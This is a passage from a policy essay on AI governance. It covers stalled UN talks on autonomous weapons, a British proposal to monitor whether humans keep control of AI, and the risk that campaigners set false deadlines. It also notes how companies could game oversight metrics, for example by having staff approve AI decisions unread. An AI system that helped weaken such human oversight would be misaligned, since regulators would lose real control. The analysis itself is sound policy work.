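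Governments may also fail to agree on the lines. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots" (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations towards binding limits on autonomous weapons to begin by 2026. In November, countries agreed only to work on a possible accord for two more years. The United States also opposes a global regulator for AI, according to the *Hürriyet Daily News* article "AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules" (2026).

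On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposal does not specify an act that an inspector could identify as a violation, as a red line would. Much of the proposal, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is monitoring. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. Burnham hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to this in 2027.

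Monitoring of human influence could go further and track who makes important decisions, how much AI research people still direct, and how long they would need to take over work from AI. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know where the boundary is, or which of many small changes will matter. It could also reveal a combined loss that no single company or ministry would notice. The monitoring would have to be frequent, though. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) mentions Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its AI development work. That was the company's estimate for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, so a survey every January would not have detected the rise until the next year.

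The main weakness of monitoring is that people can grow used to a decline and do nothing about it. Companies can also manipulate the measures. If regulators count decisions that a person has approved, a company can employ someone to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day without reading them.

A better policy would decide in advance which reading requires which action, as Pace and colleagues did when they chose the readings at which they would stop adding nutrients to a lake. A regulator could test how long a hospital takes to run its planning without AI, and forbid further automation there if it takes more than a week. The one-week limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and hospitals might prepare specially for the test. But the rule would cover the slow loss of skills that a ban on dangerous systems misses, and the regulator would not have to decide each year whether the latest small decline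 was serious.

### False deadlines

Campaigners often attach a date to a red line, and a chosen date is easy to mistake for one when a real opportunity ends. The Global Call for AI Red Lines argues that waiting beyond 2026 could leave less room for effective action, but it does not claim that action will be impossible on 1 January 2027. In late November 2026, politicians were already naming new dates. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported one, and Burnham said the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027.

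A warning can also become more definite as people repeat it. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, but added that this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham passed on this qualification, and his office said the world was approaching a tipping point, but he also told Parliament, "We're at the tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

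Suppose the last chance to start a rescue is equally likely to fall at the end of any year from 2027 to 2046, and campaigners announce that the deadline is the end of 2030. In January 2031 there is still an 80% chance that it is not too late to start, but supporters who believed the date have a reason to give up, and those who didn't may distrust the next warning. Announcing the date can also do harm before it passes. A ten-year research programme that began in January 2027 would have a 55% chance of finishing by the real deadline, but nobody who expected only four years would start it. A government might rush into a measure it could not undo. Anyone who treated 2030 as a safe time to begin would be ignoring a 15% chance that it was already too late.

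There is little direct evidence on how large these effects are. Climatewire's *Climate ‘Tipping Point’ Language Doesn’t Spur Action* (2024) describes a paper warning that talk of tipping points does little to encourage action by the public or policymakers. This gives reason to doubt the benefits of such language but does not measure the harm from a missed date.

Deadlines can help if people understand that the dates are chosen. In an experimental game run by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups that also had to reach a target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one. A government can set interim targets without claiming that missing one means catastrophe.

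To describe the danger accurately, campaigners could give the chance of success for several starting years, as climate researchers have done. In the example, they would say that a rescue started in 2030 has an 85% chance of being in time, and one started in 2035 has a 60% chance. A reader in 2031 would know that the delay had lowered the chance of success but that starting at once was still worthwhile.
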